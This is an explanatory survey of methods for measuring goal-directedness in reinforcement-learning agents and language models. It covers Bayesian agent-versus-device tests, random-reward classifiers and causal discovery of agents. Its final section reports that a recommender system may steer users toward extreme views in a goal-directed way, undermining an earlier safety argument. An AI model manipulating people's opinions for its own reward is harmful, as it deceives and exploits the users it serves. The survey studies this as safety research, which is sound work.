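# Measuring goal-directedness in reinforcement-learning agents and language models

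## What is to be measured, and what would count as a test

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. It is one ingredient of agency and is hard to define. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, adopted the view from the literature that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He formally defined entity, action and perception, but left the pursuit of goals undefined. Since 2018 several groups have tried to fill that gap with procedures for classifying or scoring a system's goal-directedness, using either the system itself or a record of its behaviour. Part of the motive is practical. Many arguments that advanced AI could do great harm depend on a system pursuing a goal over long periods, and it should be possible to check whether a particular system does so.

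*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that show what a test for goal-directedness has to distinguish. The first is a thrown stone, which follows a parabola. Newtonian physics gives the path directly, whereas someone who claimed that the stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain why it takes a parabola to get there. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short and both predict what it does. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This neural network maps a board position to a move and plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to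 win at Go" takes only a few words.

Dennett calls the strategy that works on AlphaGo the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. A person who leaves a queen undefended against a chess program expects to lose it, even without knowing the program's code. The physical stance, which suits the stone, means predicting from the laws of physics and the system's constitution. As *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) puts it, Dennett's view is that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, because ascribing goals can be more or less useful for prediction. It also varies with the observer. Orseau and colleagues openly accept that their verdict depends on what the observer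 already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance.

### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action given what it observes. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, and its policy is to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, for instance +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. This mouse's expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Reward* is utility given step by step.

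A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, suppose the mouse is in a corridor of five cells with cheese in the last one. The cells are the states, and stepping left or right are the actions. The transition probabilities give the chance that a step leads to each cell (on a slippery floor, the mouse might sometimes stay where it is), and reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum of discounted rewards.

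A programmer can compute an optimal policy from an MDP. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does the reverse, inferring the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. For example, an observer who sees the mouse walk right from every cell concludes that there is a reward at the right-hand end.

### Why "it maximises something" carries no information

That inference is much weaker than it looks. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in a finite MDP. Relabel the actions so that the policy takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ the list of rewards, one for each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

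$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

in every state. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state to a system that follows the policy from there on, so the inequality requires that no single departure from the policy leads to somewhere better. Now let the reward be the same number $c$ everywhere. Every state then has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$, no action leads anywhere better than any other, and the left-hand side is zero whatever the policy was. With a constant reward, the mouse that walks to the cheese is optimal, and so is a mouse that walks into the wall for ever.

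Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue and proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates. They prefer a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. They also penalise large rewards, which, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, pushes the solution towards a reward that is non-zero in only a few states. These heuristics are sensible for picking a goal if one assumes that the system has one, but they don't help test that assumption. MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction between inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to identify the goal a system is optimising, and a measure of goal-directedness, which estimates to what extent the system is optimising any goal.

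A constant reward has the excuse of being a degenerate case, since it makes every policy optimal at once. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used a construction without that excuse. Take any deterministic policy, and let $h$ stand for everything that has happened so far. Define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

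Over $T$ steps the policy collects a total reward of $T$, and any policy that departs from it collects less. The policy is therefore optimal for a utility function constructed to fit it. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table filled in at random. Each maximises expected utility for some utility function, but few people would say that any of them has a goal.

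Shah was responding to an argument about AI risk that starts from coherence theorems. These theorems, the best known of which is due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. Some people had concluded that a sufficiently intelligent system must therefore be goal-directed. Shah replied that in a deterministic world the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, which an observer can always supply by ranking whatever history the system chose above the ones it did not. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) reduces Shah's reasoning to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts that the argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and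 goals. Grace (2021) also argued against Shah, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. That dispute is mostly about what advanced systems will tend to become. The first premise is still a problem for measuring existing systems, because the twitching robot would pass a test that only checks whether some utility function fits.

### Four ways out

One remedy is to restrict what the goal may be about. MacDermott and colleagues require the tester to name the target variables in advance. If the variable for the mouse is whether it gets the cheese, a utility function that rewards particular muscle movements is ruled out. Shah notes that the coherence theorems also become more interesting when utility attaches to states of the world at a moment instead of whole histories. But this restriction excludes goals that concern histories, such as wanting to win without having cheated.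 The score also always depends on which variables the tester picked, so a mouse that cares about warmth may score poorly when the variable is cheese.

A tester can also penalise complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues discuss weighting each description by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves its prior probability. This deals with both trivial utility functions. Suppose a system can move in four directions and passes through twenty different situations. A utility function that rewards exactly its behaviour has to list twenty moves at two bits each, or 40 bits in all. A constant utility function takes almost no bits to write down, but it rates all four moves alike, so it gives each actual move a probability of 1/4. Specifying the actual moves then takes two bits each, which is again 40 bits. Neither improves on a bare list of what the system did.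 "It is heading for the red balloon", with four balloons to choose from, takes two bits, and no more are needed if that goal leaves one best move in each situation and the system always makes it. The weakness of this method is that length depends on the language of description. A goal that is short in one language may be long in another, although the choice of language affects predictions less as the record of behaviour grows.

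Changing the environment can show something about a system that a fixed record of its behavior cannot. In Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), two programs play noughts and crosses identically, but one computes the best move from the rules and the other looks it up in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, and the second loses to almost anyone. For Shah, most of what people mean by saying a system has a goal is that the goal lets them predict what the system will do in circumstances it has not met before. AlphaGo's policy network would presumably do no better than the table if someone reversed the rules of Go, so a tester who changes the rules and a tester who relies on the brevity of "it wants to win" could reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

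The two noughts-and-crosses programs also differ on the inside, and a tester with access to the code could tell them apart without changing the rules. Shah expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Testers usually look inside a neural network by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from the network's activations. Finding knowledge inside a system does not establish that the system uses it. Shah describes a possible agent whose inner workings predict the future very accurately but have no effect on its actions. He also points out that many humans are goal-directed without having a goal built into the brain that they use to choose actions, so failing to find a stored goal is only weak evidence that a system is not goal-directed.

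### When a measure answers to evidence

Each remedy involves a choice, and a formula built on that choice will return numbers even if the choice was a bad one. Researchers often check a new formula on clear cases, where random behaviour should score low and a system that always takes the uniquely best action should score high. These checks are worth making, but they compare the formula with intuitions researchers already had. People want a measure for systems about which they have no clear intuitions or disagree, and the checks don't establish whether the score reflects a real property of those systems.

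Psychologists have long had the same trouble with intelligence and anxiety, because they have no independent standard against which to check their tests. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the concept it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They argued that a concept gets its content from a network of lawful connections to other concepts and to observations, and that researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts. If the scores do not, either the test or the theory behind the concept may be wrong, so evidence about the test can lead researchers to revise the concept.

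The most obvious mistake in measuring goal-directedness is to measure competence instead. A clumsy system may be trying hard at a task that a skilled one completes almost by habit, and a test that only counts successes will rank them by skill. With this kind of mistake in mind, we can judge the evidence for any of the measures by asking four questions.

1. *Has anyone run the measure on a system that its authors did not build to suit it?* Authors who choose the environment, the list of candidate goals and the behaviour can arrange for a clean result. A language model that a company trained for other purposes offers no such guarantee.

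2. *Could the result have gone against them?* "It maximises some utility function" fails here completely, since no behaviour could count against it. A measure does better if its authors could have found, say, that a system everyone calls an agent scores no higher than chance.

3. *Does it agree with independent measures of the same thing, and differ from measures of other things?* Psychologists call the agreement convergent validity and the difference discriminant validity. Two tests of goal-directedness should rank the same systems in roughly the same order, and neither ranking should turn out to be a ranking by size or general ability.

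4. *Does it predict new behaviour?* Someone who has scored a system in one setting should be able to forecast something about it in another, and to do so better than a person who knows only how well it performed in the first. The score that a table-reading program earns under the ordinary rules of noughts and crosses ought to give some warning of what happens when the rules change.

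## Agent or device: a Bayesian test on gridworld trajectories

*Agents and Devices* presents the earliest of these procedures. Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a system is an agent from a record of what it observed and did at each step. They call a system an *agent* if an observer describes it by naming the function it optimises, and a *device* if the observer describes it directly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They intend the two descriptions as formal counterparts of Dennett's intentional and physical stances. An observer can describe any system either way, so the result depends on which description would have predicted the record better.

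### How the test scores a record

An observer does not know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so the test averages over many. On the device side, each candidate rule gives the recorded outputs some probability, given the recorded inputs. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each rule was beforehand, is the device mixture $M_d$. The agent mixture $M_g$ is the same sort of average over goals. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, which then cancels out of Bayes' rule:

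$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

If the record is twice as probable under the agent mixture, the system is an agent with probability 2/3.

In their experiments there are four possible moves, and a device's next move depends only on its *context*, meaning the kind of cell in front of it and the last move it made. Before seeing any data, the test treats every way of distributing probability over the four moves as equally likely in each context. Let $T_{c,i}$ be the number of times the system made move $i$ in context $c$, and $T_c$ the total number of moves it made there. Averaging over all the distributions gives

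$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

This amounts to a running prediction in which the next move is $i$ with probability $(T_{c,i}+1)/(T_c+4)$. Each move starts with probability 1/4, which rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on if the system keeps repeating that move.

An agent is a planner that sometimes makes mistakes. For each candidate goal $u$, a program works out the best moves from every position. The planner takes one of the best moves with probability $1-\epsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\epsilon$, a scheme that reinforcement-learning researchers call epsilon-greedy. Since nobody knows the system's error rate, Orseau and colleagues integrate over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. Suppose $b_k$ moves tie for best at step $k$, and $T^+$ of the $T$ recorded moves were among the best. The probability of the record under goal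 $u$ is then

$$\pi_u = \left(\prod_{k\ \text{best}} \frac{1}{b_k}\right)\left(\prod_{k\ \text{not best}} \frac{1}{4-b_k}\right)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

The two products divide the probability among moves that are equally good or equally bad. The last factor comes from the integral over error rates. With four goals of equal weight, $M_g$ is the average of the four values of $\pi_u$.

### Ten moves to the right

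Suppose a system has just moved right and has an empty cell in front of it. It moves right ten more times, always in this same context, and each move is the only best one for reaching a particular goal. The device mixture gives these moves a probability of $\frac14 \times \frac25 \times \dots \times \frac{10}{13} = 1/286$. A planner with that goal gives them 1/11. The goal has a weight of 1/4 and the other three goals can only add to the total, so $M_g$ is at least 1/44. The posterior probability of an agent is therefore at least

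$$\frac{1/44}{1/44 + 1/286} = \frac{13}{15}$$

or about 87%. If the tenth move had gone astray, the two probabilities would have been 1/1320 and 1/2860, and the bound would have dropped to 13/19, about 68%.

A single context is the easiest case for a device, since "keep going right" covers the whole record. Suppose the ten best moves had instead been split evenly across five contexts. The device mixture starts again from 1/4 in each context, so it gives the record a probability of 1/100,000. The agent mixture still gives at least 1/44, so the posterior probability of an agent is above 99.9%. A goal predicts well when it replaces many separate rules, which is why other researchers describe the test as one of compression.

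The result also depends on the layout of the environment. In an open room, two moves are often equally good, so the planner's probability is split between them. If that happened at all ten steps, 1/11 would shrink to 1/11,264, and the test would attribute the straight walk to a device unless another goal explained it better. A narrow corridor leaves fewer equally good moves, so a walk there is more likely to be attributed to an agent.

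### Four balloons in a maze

Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated maze with red, green, blue and magenta balloons in fixed positions. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. Each balloon is a candidate goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. A device can distinguish six kinds of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four colours) and four possible last moves. This makes 24 contexts and $4^{24}$ deterministic devices, more than $10^{14}$.

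The scores below are negative log likelihoods, $-\ln M_d$ and $-\ln M_g$. Lower is better, and a difference of $d$ between the two means odds of $e^d$ to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
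| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |
| Changed goals midway, agent model can switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Same path, agent model cannot switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |

In another run, the triangle followed walls, turning whenever it met one. A reactive rule predicts this path much better than a goal of avoiding walls, which an observer might attribute to it. The figures for this run are inconsistent, since the scores, 20.09 and 45.55, differ by 25.46, but the posterior implies a gap of 17.24. Either gap strongly favors the device hypothesis. The circling run has a smaller error, where the formula gives 18.08 for 25 steps spread over four contexts, and the posterior agrees with that value.

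The triangle on the slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds in favour of an agent are still about 98,000 to 1. For the triangle that went straight to its balloon, they are about 940 to 1. Encouragingly, inefficient movement did not rule out the agent description, but the inefficient triangle is surely not a hundred times more goal-directed than the efficient one. The posterior measures how sure the observer should be that the system is an agent, not how goal-directed the system is, and it tends to become more extreme as the trajectory gets longer.

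The random run shows another limit of having only two options. The posterior for a device is 0.92, but guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored $100 \ln 4$, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Both descriptions therefore predict the moves worse than chance, though the device description is closer to it. The posterior alone doesn't show this, so the raw scores are needed too. MEG, the later measure from MacDermott and colleagues, compares predictions with chance directly.

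The triangle that switched targets headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Orseau and colleagues scored this path with an agent model that allows the goal to change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. For a system that never changes its goal, allowing for changes lowers the log-probability of the path under the agent model by at most $\ln(t+1)$ after $t$ steps, or about 4.6 after a hundred steps. For the triangle's path, the test overwhelmingly favors an agent if the model allows the goal to change and a device if it doesn't. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends the general claim that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. In this test, the frame includes the list of agents that the observer is willing to consider.

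These runs show that the formulas work as intended on easy cases. Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle themselves, along paths they chose as clear examples of reactive or purposeful movement, and they also chose the goals and the devices. They did not test any trained agents. They suggest comparing the verdicts with human judgements but did not do so.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the planner uses the map of the maze and its own position, while a device uses only one cell and one previous move. A system that looked up its next move in a table of positions, without planning, would be classified as an agent if the table happened to lead to a balloon. And because the planner's map is correct, if a system falsely believes that an open corridor is blocked and sensibly goes around it, the detour looks like a series of random errors. Dennett's stance ascribes beliefs as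 well as desires. The general version of the framework allows for an imperfect model of the environment, but the experiments do not use one.

### When a device can contain a planner

One could avoid hand-picking devices by including all of them. Orseau and colleagues describe a device mixture that contains every computable program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. This mixture eventually learns to predict any computable behaviour, but it also blurs the test's distinction between agents and devices.

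One of those programs is an interpreter for agents, which reads the description of a goal, computes the best moves and outputs them. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, any agent with a goal of $\ell$ bits is also a device of about $c+\ell$ bits. So $M_d \geq 2^{-c} M_g$, and the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed $2^c$ to 1. With a ten-bit interpreter, the limit is 1024 to 1, even if the system pursues its goal flawlessly for years. The limit also depends on the programming language, because the interpreter is very short in a language with a built-in planning command.

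Their remedy is the *speed prior*, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length, so a device that plans internally gets a lower weight. The planning in an agent description is still not counted, however, and if any device can also be represented as an agent, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest handicapping agents too, for example by giving a goal of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. For a 20-bit goal, this is an extra factor of about one in a million. They do not derive the factor of two in the exponent, and a different handicap could change the result in close cases. The maze experiments do not show which handicap is right, because they use the small hand-built sets of goals and devices.

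### Random goals and trained policies

There seems to be no published run of the 2018 test on a trained policy. The nearest thing is a related method from Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, who replace the hand-picked goals with random ones. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- pick a policy at random from all possible policies;
- assign a random reward to every state or transition, then take a policy that is optimal or nearly so for those rewards;
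- do the same, but with rewards in only a few places and almost nothing elsewhere (a *sparse* reward function).

The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is a ratio, such as

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

A score above 1 means that optimising a random reward is more likely to produce this policy than choosing a policy at random. Nobody can compute the ratio by listing all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability $p$ to a policy having come from optimising a reward, the estimated score is $p/(1-p)$. The random policies correspond to the devices in the 2018 test. Comparing sparse rewards with dense ones gives another version of the score, meant to identify systems that look far ahead.

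They first tried this on 10,000 small Markov decision processes with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy ever chose an action that left it in the same state. Policies that did so looked random, while those that kept more states within reach looked goal-directed. This fits earlier theoretical work on power-seeking, but it is a rather indirect sign of having a goal, and it may count against a system that stays put because it has reached its goal. When the transitions were less structured, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, so the classifier had little to detect. In that case, the fact that a policy is optimal for some reward function is no evidence that anyone optimised it, much as Ng and Russell's result would suggest.

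Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard training environment in which a simulated taxi picks up a passenger and drives them to their destination. They trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups. The classifiers placed policies trained on Taxi's own reward firmly in the dense group, even though that reward is fairly sparse, with the large reward coming only on delivery. Xu and Rivera suspect this is because a taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, whereas a policy trained on random sparse rewards can collect them repeatedly by going round in a loop. Policies with an added search procedure, which plans by simulating possible continuations, scored about as goal-directed as the policies they were built from, and lower with some of the less accurate classifiers. Xu and Rivera had expected them to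 score higher.

Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive and put them in an appendix. Still, this is a harder test than the balloons, because the predictions could fail and some did. The failures are hard to interpret. Either the classifiers measured something other than goal-directedness or the expectation about Taxi was wrong, and Xu and Rivera had no independent measure to determine which.

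In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. The training signal came either from every token (the word fragments that the model handles) or from one or ten random tokens in each sequence. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, and it correctly ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of problems by how many tokens had supplied the signal. The activations therefore reflect how sparse the training signal was. The experiment does not test whether a model that learned from one token per sequence is more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera assume that it is, by analogy with the sparse rewards in their definition.

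### Can behaviour separate agents from devices at all?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) raise a more basic doubt in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any finite record contains. The observer may attribute to the system a belief that it is in any imagined environment, along with a condition for success, if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

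They prove that a system is *uniquely* optimal for some such combination exactly when it is deterministic. One half of the proof resembles Shah's construction of a utility function to fit any policy. For any deterministic system, we can define a world in which the first departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible, so each of its actions is the only right one. A randomising system can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic systems that would each do just as well.

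McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem of a sort and present it as a challenge to the 2018 Bayesian approach. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and question whether anyone can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents in this way. Watching for longer does not help, because if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version will be permissible after the next observation. The update must follow a modified form of Bayes' rule in which the system also assumes that it has not yet succeeded.

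The theorem defeats any test based only on whether some goal fits a system's behavior. The 2018 test compares how well a goal predicts that behavior with how well a reactive rule does, and a penalty for complexity rules out a world tailored to the system's every move, just as it rules out Shah's utility functions. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot rank permissible attributions, and so leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The theorem does show that separating agents from devices depends entirely on the priors and the choice of hypotheses, which the observer supplies.

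They suspect that the missing piece involves limited cognition, and one of their examples is directly relevant to the epsilon-greedy planner. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether the first has already gone by. A driver who always turns off will take the first exit, and one who never turns off will miss both, so the best strategy without memory is to decide at random. A test that treats randomness as error would wrongly penalize this strategy.

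### Small choices and lucky rocks

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to defining agents by compression. One is that in very simple settings, such as a single choice between two options, a system's policy already has a very short description that no goal can shorten. This holds exactly under the 2018 formulas. Suppose a mouse can go only left or right, always in the same context, with one candidate goal on each side. The device mixture and the agent mixture then give every possible record the same probability, so the posterior stays at 1/2 however often the mouse repeats its choice.

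Their other objection is that compression depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so it might pass as an agent. This worry is justified for the device and agent mixtures in the maze experiments. A ball rolling ten cells towards a balloon would produce the same record as the system in the worked example and get the same 13/15. A richer set of devices would help, because "always do the same thing" is one of the shortest programs.

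A definition by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which Xu and Rivera compare with the 2018 test, goes further in this direction. For a given goal and set of expectations about the world, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy at that goal, then subtracts the length of a description of the goal and the expectations. The policy's score is the largest difference that any choice of goal and expectations gives. A trivial program can stay put, so the rock scores near zero. Nobody can compute the score, because that would require searching over all possible goals and finding the shortest program for each level of success.

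Orseau and colleagues could also reply that if "it wants to block the pipe" were someone's best way to predict the rock, that person would be right to treat it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues want the test to depend on why the behaviour suits the goal, and they count a system as an agent only if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but an observer can't learn that from a record of the rock sitting in a pipe it fits.

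## Finding agents by changing how their actions affect the world

A tester can widen the pipe to see whether the rock would adapt. Kenton and colleagues based their definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. They propose that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. In their paper, published in 2022 with a journal version in 2023, they turn the definition into a procedure that takes experimental results and returns a diagram of which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

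### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, it can succeed by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

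$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. Changing either parameter can reverse this.

| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Utility of choosing right | Utility of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

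In the first row, a wind-up mouse that always turns right does as well as a live one. They behave differently in the second row, where a live mouse that knows the cheese has moved will start going left.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone placing it in the same squares repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier rounds, and recording its behaviour once that behaviour has settled. Moving the cheese in every round gives the mouse a chance to adapt. If the tester secretly moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse's behaviour has settled, the mouse will go the wrong way, but this is not evidence against its being an agent.

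### Mechanism variables and terminal edges

The example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and its utility $U$. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The choice's mechanism $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, the position's mechanism $\tilde{X}$ is the slip parameter $p$, and the utility's mechanism $\tilde{U}$ is the cheese parameter $q$.

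An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second while the tester holds everything else fixed. The ordinary arrows run from choice to position to utility. The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, because the mouse's rule depends on what will happen after it acts. Most causal models have no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. An agent's mechanism does depend on other mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues use this dependence to find agents.

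These arrows show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese. They don't show that it wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets any. For this, Kenton and colleagues define a *terminal edge*. An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal if it passes two checks:

1. $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the tester has stopped $W$ from affecting anything else.
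2. $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the tester has stopped $V$ from affecting anything else.

The arrow from the ice to the decision rule fails the first check. If the mouse gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care how slippery the ice is. The arrow from the cheese to the decision rule passes because utility has no downstream effects to remove.

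The second check identifies systems that adapt because of what their actions bring about. A clockwork mouse could have a wire from the cheese dispenser to its steering, so that moving the cheese turns its wheels. Its rule would then change with the location of the cheese, just like the live mouse's. But if the floor carried each mouse to a random square whatever it did, the wire would still turn the clockwork mouse's wheels, while a live mouse that understood this would have no reason to respond to the cheese.

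### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 first finds all the arrows by *leave-one-out* discovery. To test whether $W$ affects $V$, the tester fixes every other variable, including the mechanisms, then sets $W$ to different values and compares the resulting distributions of $V$. If they differ for any combination of the fixed values, there is an arrow from $W$ to $V$. The method also works when the arrows form a loop, as when two agents each adapt to the other's rule. Algorithm 1 then applies the two checks to each arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal edges.

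Algorithm 2 classifies the variables without further experiments. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, a utility if one leads out of its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. It assigns decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges to the same agent. The mouse example has only one terminal edge, from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, so the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is a chance variable. The tester does not have to know beforehand which variables are decisions and which are utilities, but the set of variables must include both.

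Leave-one-out discovery would take a lot of testing. Even if each of the six variables in the mouse example took only two values, the tester would have to compare $6 \times 2^5 = 192$ distributions, and the mouse would need time to learn whenever the tester wanted to see its rule. Twenty variables would require more than ten million distributions. In an online discussion of the paper, Kenton suggested that testers could use more efficient discovery algorithms or merge variables. He expected that merging would not usually change whether the procedure finds any agency, but he had no results on this. The paper warns that how finely the variables are divided may affect whether agents are discovered.

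A tester also has to try the right changes. An optimal mouse changes its rule only when $p$ or $q$ crosses 0.5, so a tester who compared $q = 0.9$ with $q = 0.6$ would see no response and wrongly conclude that the mouse was indifferent to the cheese.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram, with every decision, utility and agent in place, if the system satisfies five assumptions:

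1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent acts optimally in every situation, whatever changes the tester makes to the mechanisms.
3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The tester can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

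The central step of the proof uses the fifth assumption, which lets the tester make an agent's utility equal 1 when it chooses option 1 and 0 when it chooses option 0. An optimal agent will choose option 1, then switch to option 0 if the tester reverses the connection. Its rule for choosing changed in response to a change in how its utility works, so a terminal edge must appear. The other assumptions prevent terminal edges from appearing where they shouldn't.

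Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and the others more benign. That is reasonable for a theorem about ideal agents, but the second and third assumptions are demanding for a test of real systems. A mouse that picks the better side only 80% of the time violates the second. The violation needn't matter much, because a tester would still notice the mouse's preference switching sides.

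Violations of the third could be worse. If the floor carries the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice, all its rules are equally good, so an ideal agent would behave the same way wherever the cheese was. But a real mouse might well keep running towards the cheese out of habit. The second check would then remove the terminal edge, and the procedure would put the live mouse in the same class as the clockwork one.

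The fourth assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The procedure identifies decisions by their incoming terminal edges, so the theorem requires the assumption that only decisions have such edges. This assumption is acceptable if the aim is to define agents, but then the theorem is not evidence that the definition identifies the right systems. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure will find any given decision, but warn that it may then produce false positives.

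### Diagrams of familiar systems

Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to several systems by working out what the experiments would show, without running any. These cases can test whether the definition gives sensible answers, but not whether it works with noisy data or imperfect learners.

One example is a recommender system, which may get more clicks by nudging people towards extreme views that are easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed with others that engineers reward such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The system would then apparently gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But engineers often build user models from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. This path from users' reactions to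 the policy appears in the diagram of mechanisms but not in the ordinary diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing people in a goal-directed way after all, which corrects the earlier safety argument.

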